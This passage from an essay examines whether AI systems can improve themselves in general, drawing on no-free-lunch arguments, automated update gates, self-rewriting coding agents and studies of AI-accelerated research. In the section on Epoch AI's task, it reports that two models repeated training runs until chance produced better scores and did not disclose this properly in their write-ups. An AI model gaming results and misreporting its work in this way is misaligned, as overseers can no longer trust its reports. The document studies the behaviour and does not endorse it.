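One objection to this line of reasoning is that a learner has not become better at solving problems if its score rises because it has arranged to face easier ones. Similarly, a chess player who switches to weaker opponents will win more games without playing any better.

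To test the objection, we can separately measure the learner's performance on the tasks it chooses and on a target set that somebody else fixed in advance. For example, the values in a row of boxes might either never decrease or never increase, with the same unknown direction in every row. The player may ask for one practice row of a particular kind. We score its first look in that row, and it may then open the other boxes. Afterwards it has to find a coin on the first look in an ordinary row.

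| Practice row | Success on the practice row | Success on an ordinary row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full of coins | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary | 50% | 62.5% |
| Contains both coins and empty boxes | 50% | 75% |

A row full of coins gives a perfect score but reveals nothing about the direction. A mixed row always reveals the direction, because only one end has a coin. An ordinary row reveals it half the time. The objection is right about the first player, whose score rose only because the task was easy. But the third player also chose its own practice task, and it did better on a target set it had no part in choosing.

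The sorting program passes a similar test if the target is a thousand searches of one randomly ordered list. Even if we treat sorting as part of its method and count the comparisons, it needs only about 19 million steps instead of 500 million. It fails if the target is a single search in each of a thousand unsorted lists. The bank forecaster passes if the target is its own average error. That error can't distinguish between the two announcements, but a target of keeping banks open would.

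Even when a learner chooses its practice tasks, the original theorem still applies to any fixed target distribution that the learner cannot influence. If that distribution is uniform, practice on chosen tasks cannot help. The learner can improve on a given set of target problems only if its practice tasks have something in common with them, or if it can also change the target problems, as the sorting program does.

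### Updates that depend on the test

Some writers have tried to prove limits on self-improvement without averaging over problems. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) keeps the true measure of performance, J, fixed and lets the proposed updates depend on the test that judges them. In its model, a system replaces its current program p with a candidate q only if an automated gate approves. The gate could be a set of tests or a model that reviews code. It must always reach a decision, although J may be impossible to compute.

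No gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses a simple score J, which is 1 if a program stops and prints 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise.

1. Let the current program p print 0, so its score is 0.
2. Write a candidate q that runs the gate on the pair p and q. If the gate accepts q, then q prints 0. If the gate rejects q, then q prints 1. A classical result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.
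3. If the gate accepts q, it has approved a program that is no better than p.
4. If the gate rejects q, it has turned down a genuine improvement.

Making the gate's decisions random does not solve the problem. If the gate had at most a one-third chance of error on every pair, an ordinary program could check every possible sequence of coin tosses and take the majority verdict, which would always be right. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a human.

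Like the worst-case theorem in machine-learning textbooks, this result shows that every method fails somewhere. It requires no assumption about P(f), but it gives no reason to expect failures to be common. Moser and colleagues state that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement. A gate that accepts an update only with a valid proof of improvement never approves a bad update. It will miss infinitely many good ones, but it could still accept an endless series of other good ones.

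The guarantees hold again if the gate tests a limited number of candidates and gives each a limited time. The gate can then run them all, and the self-referring candidate no longer works because it would have to run the whole gate within its own time limit. But the guarantees now apply to the score within the time limit, and Moser and colleagues show that this score can rise while the true score falls.

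Their construction uses programs that solve some tasks quickly and others too slowly for the test. Each update makes one slow task fast and stops solving another slow task altogether. With ten tasks, the scores are:

| Updates accepted | Tasks solved in time (measured score) | Tasks solved too slowly | All tasks solved (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
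| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The gate's measurements are correct, and every version beats the previous one within the time limit. Yet the system has become worse on the fixed target while improving on the test. This doesn't require any candidate to deceive the gate or refer to itself. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the lost tasks.

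### Training on one's own output

Another impossibility argument keeps the true distribution of the data fixed and lets the training data depend on the model. Suppose each new version of a model trains on a mixture of fresh data, with share α, and the previous version's output, with share 1 − α. Let μ_t be the average of some quantity in the output of version t, and μ* its true average. Then

μ_(t+1) = (1 − α) μ_t + α μ* + ξ_t,

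where ξ_t is the random error from training on a finite sample.

The fresh data pull the average back towards the truth. If α is zero, there are no fresh data to correct the errors, which add up like the steps of a random walk. If the errors in each round are independent with standard deviation σ, the average will typically be about 10σ from its starting point after 100 rounds. With 10% fresh data, a model that starts at the truth will typically stay within about 2.3σ of it. According to this argument, a system that relies less and less on outside data will drift away from reality, so it cannot improve without limit on its own.

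The calculation is correct for the process it describes, but it assumes that the errors stay the same size and that the model imitates its own output without checking it. If each round used a much larger sample than the last, the errors could shrink fast enough for their total to stay bounded. More importantly, a system can test what it produces. A program that plays games against itself generates all its own positions, but the rules of the game determine who wins. The argument includes this exception for cases where a formal system, such as a game engine or compiler, supplies the right answer. It also includes the caveat that a checker which is itself a trained model may drift too.

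A related theorem, the data-processing inequality, is that processing data can never increase the information they contain about whatever produced them. It does not measure how useful the processed data are. Sorting a list adds no information about its items, but it can cut a search from 500,000 looks to 20. The inequality also does not limit what a learner can gain from new observations. A coding agent that invents its own exercises without outside data and runs its solutions learns from the results what its programs do. How much this helps with other work depends on what that work has in common with the exercises.

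## General intelligence, universal intelligence and limited resources

Step 2 of the argument against self-improvement takes "general" ability to mean ability over all possible problems. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

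### LeCun and Hassabis

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides. LeCun objected that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialized. We think of ourselves as general, he said, "but it's simply an illusion". He said people play chess badly compared with machines because people lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves. He added that computers mastered calculus decades ago, while robots still cannot do what any cat can. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in Paris, in which he called the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) a misnomer for the same reason.

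Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is the ability to act well in every computable environment. He agreed that in practice, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies, any finite system has to specialize to some degree around the target distribution it is learning. But he thought generality concerns what a system could learn. He called human brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, after the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and said they could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented it, along with science and the 747.

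LeCun and his co-authors later replied that, even if brains are roughly Turing machines, people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, 60 yes-or-no inputs have about 10¹⁸ combinations, and so there are about 2 to the power of 10¹⁸ ways to label them. A machine with 10¹⁵ bits of memory, or 125 terabytes, can be in at most 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ states, so it can store only a tiny fraction of the labellings. With roughly a thousand times more memory, it could store any one of them. LeCun's point holds for every fixed amount of memory, and Hassabis's holds if memory can grow, so the two are compatible.

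The machine can store only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings. This limit looks less confining given that nearly all the labellings it excludes are patternless, and nobody could write one of those down in less than 10¹⁵ bits.

LeCun has a better example from vision. Suppose a surgeon rewired a person's optic nerve so that neighbouring points in a scene ended up far apart in the visual cortex. LeCun argued in an earlier interview that the person could never relearn to see, because neurons there connect mostly to their neighbours. The person would therefore be blind to patterns that do exist in the scene. Machines need not share this limit, since image networks still predicted well when Goldblum and colleagues gave them tables of unrelated columns.

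The two men's views of the AI systems of the day were closer than their quarrel suggests. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos a month later that Hassabis considered current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and that both men doubted large language models were a path to it.

### No free lunch and finite energy

In February 2026 LeCun put his case in writing with Goldfeder and two other co-authors. They require a definition of AGI to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. They reject definitions that cover everything computable as infeasible. They call definitions that cover only what humans do, or only economically valuable work, inconsistent, because these leave things out while using the word "general". By this reasoning no definition of "general" intelligence could be both feasible and consistent, so the dispute is partly about vocabulary. They accept this but think that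 vocabulary matters when it names the goal of a whole field.

They present two arguments for infeasibility as one. First they cite the no-free-lunch theorem, in the form that no single algorithm works best for every problem. Their second argument, introduced with "Or to frame it differently", is about energy. A system that directs finite energy towards a finite set of tasks will do better on them than one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because each task's share approaches zero in the second system.

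This second argument is about capacity, and it does not follow from the theorem. Under a uniform distribution over problems, a learner with unlimited energy, memory and time still ties with all the others, so the theorem cannot depend on a shortage of these resources. A shortage can also limit a learner where the theorem does not apply. In a world with only two tasks, playing chess and playing Go, the distribution over problems is far from uniform, and one program may well beat another at both games. But a computer with room for only one of two unrelated programs still has to do without the other.

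The capacity argument also has a gap, because each task's share approaches zero only if the system divides its energy about equally. If it spent half on the most important task, a quarter on the next, and so on, every task would get something. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues count among the infeasible definitions, does not require equal division, because it gives each environment a weight that halves with every extra bit in its shortest description, as a simplicity prior does. A finite machine cannot perform well in all environments, as Goldfeder and colleagues say, but a good weighted score requires much less.

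Elsewhere in the paper they use the theorem more carefully, to say that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target problems. This is right, but it leaves open how broad that set of problems can be. A learner can fit a class as broad as "anything with a short description", as well as a single game such as chess.

### What shared structure saves

The number of tasks a system can handle with limited memory depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose a system has 10,000 units of memory and each task needs 1,000. If the tasks share nothing, the system can hold ten of them. If 900 of the 1,000 units are the same for every task, the system stores those once and needs only 100 more per task, so it can hold 91. Infinitely many tasks would still exhaust the memory, so the capacity argument holds in the limit that Goldfeder and colleagues describe. For any finite list of tasks,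 the argument weakens as the shared part grows.

When data are scarce, sharing information across tasks can even make a broad system better than a specialist at the specialist's own task. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and each is to estimate one unknown number from ten noisy measurements, whose average has a mean squared error of 1. A specialist uses only the measurements from its own task. A rigid generalist gives the overall average as its answer to every task. A flexible generalist starts from each task's own average and moves it towards the overall average, by an amount that depends on how alike the tasks are.

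| Standard deviation of the true numbers across tasks | Specialist's error | Rigid generalist's error | Flexible generalist's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (similar tasks) | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 10 (unrelated tasks) | 1.00 | 99 | 0.99 |

On similar tasks, the flexible generalist has about a fifth of the specialist's error, because 990 measurements from other tasks help it with each task. On unrelated tasks, the rigid generalist fails badly. Goldfeder and colleagues warn of this danger, called negative transfer, in which training on one task harms another. They agree that joint training can help when tasks share an underlying structure. The flexible generalist avoids the harm by treating tasks separately when they turn out to have little in common.

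Many large language models do something similar by routing each input to a few specialized groups of parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as an admission that uniform generality does not work, but they allow that a broad system might match a specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by routing. With this exception, the argument shows only that a single system able to do everything useful would have specialized parts.

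Self-improvement depends as much on a system's total resources as on how it divides them. The capacity argument compares systems with equal resources at one moment, but a system that halves the memory each task needs, or acquires a second computer, can add tasks without giving any up. The argument limits how broad a system of a given size can be, but it does not establish the claim that step 5 depends on, that every gain brings a loss elsewhere.

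### Adaptation as the goal

Goldfeder and colleagues reject AGI as a goal and propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills rather than by a checklist, because the list of possible skills is endless. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that comes close to measuring this speed. Language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises every task five times, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and then faces ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

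Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal is close to what Hassabis defends. Both define the goal by what a system can learn, and Goldfeder and colleagues say that generality as adaptation is nearer to their proposal than the alternatives are. The positions differ in three ways. Hassabis includes everything computable, whereas Goldfeder and colleagues include only tasks with some use, without defining "use". Hassabis considers what is possible with enough time and memory, while they care about how long it takes. They also expect the best systems to consist of many different models, and doubt that language models that predict one token at a time will reach the goal.

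Their goal is in one respect more ambitious than Hassabis's. A Turing machine that needed a million years to learn carpentry would fit his description but score very badly by their definition. A system that met their definition could, after some practice, outdo people at every human task, including AI research. Whatever we call such a system, it would be capable of the general self-improvement that is impossible according to step 5.

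### Proteins, laundry and robots

The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not also fold our laundry. Goldfeder and colleagues point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which made large gains by concentrating on that one task. They predict that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry would not match a specialist at either, unless it developed specialized parts.

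General-purpose language models have moved into robotics, and they improved fast during 2026. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests in which general models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. On kitchen tasks with a simulated arm, direct control succeeded 0 to 5.5% of the time, and no model could stand a simulated humanoid up from the floor. The models did far better when they supervised a specialist policy, a separate network already trained to move the arm. Even then, the pair did worse than the specialist alone, except on tasks the specialist could not do, where the strongest models helped.

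By November the order had partly reversed. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the evaluation company Playground, ranks robot-control systems on an index built from several benchmarks. Language models take the first two places, ahead of every architecture built for robot control, though most tasks on real robots are still unsolved.

General models also improved on real robots. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 量子位, reports results from a benchmark of 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

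Specialist policies still outperformed general models at some tasks. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes an October test in which four general models outscored specialist policies at following instructions and understanding space. All four trailed a specialist at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only after a prompt to hold the handles.

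None of this refutes the strict form of the capacity argument, because the budgets were not equal. The general models are probably far larger than the specialists they beat, and a specialist trained with the same resources might beat them. But it may be impossible to train such a specialist, because recordings of robots at work are scarce compared with text and images. A system that also learns about objects and instructions from other data has an advantage that a larger budget for robot training alone may not provide. This is the situation of the flexible generalist in the table. The mixed results on manipulation suggest that some of the skill is not shared with other tasks and needs its own training.

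### Would the argument rule out human science?

AISafety.info, a website of introductions to AI safety, raises a different objection: the no-free-lunch theorems have not prevented people from using the structure of the universe for research and development. If the theorems showed that no system can become better at problems in general, that would include human beings, since the proofs apply equally to brains and computers. Yet people can now predict eclipses, cure infections and build aircraft, which their ancestors could not do, so an argument that rules out general improvement must contain a mistake.

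A defender can reply that science is specialized too. It has made people better at solving the problems of one orderly universe and worse at solving others that never come up. Goldfeder and colleagues hold a similar view, that human intelligence is both narrow and extremely useful, and Chollet accepts in his essay that civilization keeps improving. But a defender who says this has to give up the conclusion, because if specialization to one universe is compatible with four centuries of progress in physics, medicine and engineering, it is also compatible with a machine that makes the same kind of progress. AISafety.info makes the same point, that AGI has to perform well in only one universe, ours.

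The objection does not identify the faulty step, address speed or remove limits on resources. Science advanced because millions of people divided the work and built up a stock of instruments and books. No single brain holds all the knowledge this produced. Mathematics and statistics are useful in nearly every field, while much of what a chemist knows is useless to a historian. The history of science therefore resembles a broad system with shared methods and specialized parts, whose resources grew as it improved. A program working alone on a fixed computer would lack most of these advantages, though one that could copy itself and buy more computers might not.

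### Generality relative to a distribution

One way out of the quarrel over the word is to stop using it without qualification. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, treats generality as a relation between an agent A and four other things: a family of tasks, a probability distribution μ over those tasks, a measure of performance Π, and a budget B of computing power, memory, data, time and tools. The basic quantity is the agent's expected performance on a task τ drawn from μ,

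G_μ(A; B) = E_(τ∼μ)[Π(τ, A; B)].

To count as AGI relative to these choices, an agent must also satisfy nine axioms. They include breadth, which requires a minimum level of performance on nearly all tasks drawn from μ, and transfer, which requires that practice on some tasks improve performance on new ones.

In these terms, LeCun was describing a very wide family of tasks and a finite budget, while Hassabis was describing a budget that could grow as needed. Step 5 of the argument, "No system can improve in general", is incomplete because it does not specify μ or the measure of performance. It is true if μ is uniform over all functions and performance means off-training-set error, but the theorem does not settle whether it is true when μ describes the work that people pay for.

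Majumdar proves that generality depends on the task distribution μ, but the proof shows a weakness in the definition. The proof uses an agent that does well on one task and badly on another. The agent passes if μ always supplies the first task and fails if μ always supplies the second. A chess program would therefore satisfy the breadth axiom if μ contained only chess. The definition makes people specify the tasks they mean but does not require those tasks to be varied, so they have to add that requirement themselves.

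A second theorem states that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy generality. The proof moves a share η of the probability onto a task at which the agent fails, and the theorem requires η to exceed the tolerated failure rate. Suppose the breadth axiom allows failure on 5% of tasks, and the agent currently fails on none that come up. Moving 6% of the probability onto a task it fails breaks the axiom, but moving 4% does not. The change can therefore be arbitrarily small only if the tolerated failure rate is too, or if the agent is already near the limit. An agent that fails on 4.9% of tasks would no longer satisfy the axiom after a shift of little more than 0.1%.

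Majumdar also concludes that recursive self-improvement is "ill-posed" if it relies on an agent certifying that it, or its successor, is an AGI. The argument uses Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide every case of a non-trivial question about what other programs do. Like the result of Moser and colleagues on automated gates, it rules out only a test that is right about every program, and it no longer applies when running time is limited. Majumdar's agents work within a budget. If the budget limits running time and the list of tasks is finite, a tester can run the agent on every task and calculate its score. When the list is too long for that, the tester can draw tasks at random from μ and estimate the score, if μ is known and does not change.

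## Whether measured self-improvement carries over to new tasks

Researchers can test for general self-improvement by letting a system improve itself on one set of tasks and then measuring its performance on another. If self-improvement only fits a system to the tasks it is scored on, the gains should vanish on other tasks or turn into losses. Since 2025 several teams have run this test on agents that rewrite their own code.

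The no-free-lunch theorems don't predict whether measured self-improvement will carry over to new programming tasks. Such tasks are full of structure, so the outcome depends on how the old tasks are related to the new ones. Practice may help, do harm or make no difference, as with the rows of boxes that shared a direction, alternated or followed a coin toss. The theorems require losses on some problems, but those problems don't have to be other programming tasks.

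### Agents that rewrite their own code

The best-known experiment takes its name from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark score. Their agent is a Python program around a language model whose parameters never change. It starts with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then goes through 80 rounds:

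1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts a sample of benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The agents gave themselves finer editing tools, made several attempts at each task, and had a language model choose the best attempt. Zhang and colleagues ran the process separately on two benchmarks. SWE-bench problems come from real Python projects and may require changes to several files. Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file from scratch in one of several languages.

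| Benchmark used for self-improvement | Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |

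The agent that improved itself on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent that had practised there. Most of the gain from practising on Polyglot did not carry over to SWE-bench, where the agent's score rose by 4.5 points. That is nine more tasks out of 200, which could be luck. Neither agent got worse on the benchmark it had not seen. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that practised only on Polyglot's Python tasks. It did slightly better on Python and worse on other languages than the version that practised on every language, but it still far outperformed the starting agent on those other languages.

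Roughly a third of the best agent's apparent gain on Polyglot was luck or a fit to the 50 tasks used to compare agents. It scored 38.0% on those tasks but 30.7% on the whole benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. One would expect a drop like this after picking the top scorer from dozens of candidates.

One of the control experiments is also a transfer test, though Zhang and colleagues do not present it as one. The benchmarks did not measure how well the agents modified other agents. Yet progress continued when the improved agents made the modifications, whereas it soon tapered off when the original agent made them all. Getting better at ordinary programming apparently helped with self-modification too. However, the procedure for choosing which agents to modify stayed fixed, and the starting agent was deliberately simple, which left plenty of easy improvements.

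### Later systems

Several successors change how the search picks parent agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rates an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares that system with the newer Mendel system. Both systems improved agents on 60 Polyglot tasks. The agents were then tested, without further changes, on SWE-bench Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers projects in many programming languages. Unlike the Huxley agents, the Mendel agents improved on both benchmarks, and their gains also carried over more consistently to other language models.

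Improving an agent on one set of tasks can make it worse on another. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) tested three methods that improve a coding agent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Two of them, ACE and TF-GRPO, add advice drawn from earlier attempts to the model's instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, their agents solved fewer tasks than the starting agent and used 11% to 29% more text. The third method rewrites the program around the model. The rewritten program also raised the Terminal-Bench 2 scores of five other language models by 2.3 to 10.1 percentage points, or two to nine tasks.

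A better program can make up for a weaker model. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the research agent AIDE rewrote its own program using the small model Gemini 3 Flash. With the final version of the program, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench, a set of optimization contests. The much stronger Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original program and the same budget. Gains were smaller on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, and Fable 5's gain was within one standard error. Perhaps the strongest model was already doing what the new program made the others do.

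None of these agents change the language model itself. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports the results of training a model by rewarding it for solving coding tasks. The trained model improved on all six benchmarks tested, including by 4.7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro and 14.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It also gained more than 14 points on SWE-Marathon, whose builds take hours and are unlike anything in the training tasks, but this meant solving only four more tasks.

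Nearly all this evidence comes from programming tasks. It counts against the idea that each gain brings an equal loss on related tasks, but improvement at editing code is little evidence of improvement in medicine or law. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions a system called Hyperagents that can also rewrite its own procedure for making improvements, and credits it with gains across domains.

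### AI systems that do AI research

AI companies also use their models to help build the next ones, with people still involved. The evaluation organization METR spent eleven weeks studying this process from inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with access to unpublished data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures. METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other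 ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The speed-up appears in an index of many benchmarks, so fitting the models to one of them could not easily have produced it. But the tasks have clear answers, and Lorica notes that it is unclear how far the findings apply to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

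Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured one part of research, the choice and interpretation of experiments. On each of eight new machine-learning tasks they wrote, the model under test proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran them on a single graphics processor for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task was used for comparison. A model that reaches that attempt's final score in 20 hours instead of 40 has a compute multiplier of 2.

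The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Final scores, regardless of how long the model took to reach them, still double about every 14.6 months. Newer models thus reach a given result much sooner, but their final scores are improving more slowly than their speed.

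Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. None of the 540 solutions the models submitted contained a component absent from the existing literature. None of the human solutions did either, so the test does not show that models are less inventive than experts working for 40 hours.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a harder task set by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-devised method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen this method. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

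Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and neither disclosed this properly in its write-up. Two newer models fell short of the human paper's result even though the paper was probably in their training data. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, as well as having them, remains a bottleneck. They tested only one innovation, and they note that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

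### Why gains sometimes fail to carry over

A wrong bias is the only plausible explanation for weak transfer that has much to do with the theorems. A system that practises on one kind of task may acquire habits that do not suit another. The advice that ACE and TF-GRPO collected on Terminal-Bench 2 is a clear case, since it added text on SWE-bench without helping. The Darwin Gödel Machine may likewise have learned little about changing several files at once from Polyglot's single-file exercises. More varied practice might correct this problem, though more practice of the same kind would not.

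When the gap comes from too little data or compute, a larger budget closes it. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks, and its searches compared most agents on 60 tasks or fewer, so chance strongly influenced which ones looked good. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 5.0 chose experiments more efficiently when it could generate more text while thinking. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per run, against $9,123 for a human expert, so they expect a larger budget could raise the models' results substantially. Lack of compute is a less convincing explanation for Epoch AI's result, because the models had a large budget and spent part of it repeating runs to get lucky scores.

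Some tasks have no score to improve on. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function on four of their tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the human experts had been able to use the scores. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data and got poor predictions.

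The value of a research idea is even harder to score. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared the answers with those of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% between humans. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models propose research based on the literature up to 2025. The proposals resembled the research published in 2026 in broad direction, but much less in concrete approach. Agreement with human researchers is an imperfect standard, since they might reject a better idea. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that most evaluations of automated research cover only narrow tasks with results that are easy to verify. We often do not know whether gains carry over to other tasks.

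### Diminishing returns

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that self-improvement will run away, for reasons unrelated to the theorems. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very fast progress, but he thinks ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

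Suppose each unit of improvement leads to s further units in the next round. The process sustains itself if s is 1. If the loop is five times too weak to sustain itself, s is 0.2, and the first unit leads to 0.2 more, then 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25 units. If it is ten times too weak, the total is about 1.11. In both cases the system improves itself, but people must supply most of the progress.

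Diminishing returns are different from a no-free-lunch limit. Under step 5 of the argument, the gains and losses from a rewrite cancel out from the first round, however much effort goes into it. With diminishing returns, every round can bring a real gain across many tasks, but later gains are smaller or take more effort. The total gain need not have a ceiling. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on never add up to more than 2, but gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on eventually exceed any limit, though it takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach 10. Which kind of series AI research resembles has to be measured.

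The measurements so far conflict. Naam wrote in September 2026 that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment came out less than six weeks later, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses its finding that no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns had yet appeared. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But a doubled pace does not establish that the acceleration will compound, and Naam could point to the steady trend in TasteVal's final scores.

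Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed for one trip around the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Without that, growth can still be faster than exponential, so a loop that always needs some minimum time for experiments could keep accelerating without ever becoming infinitely fast.
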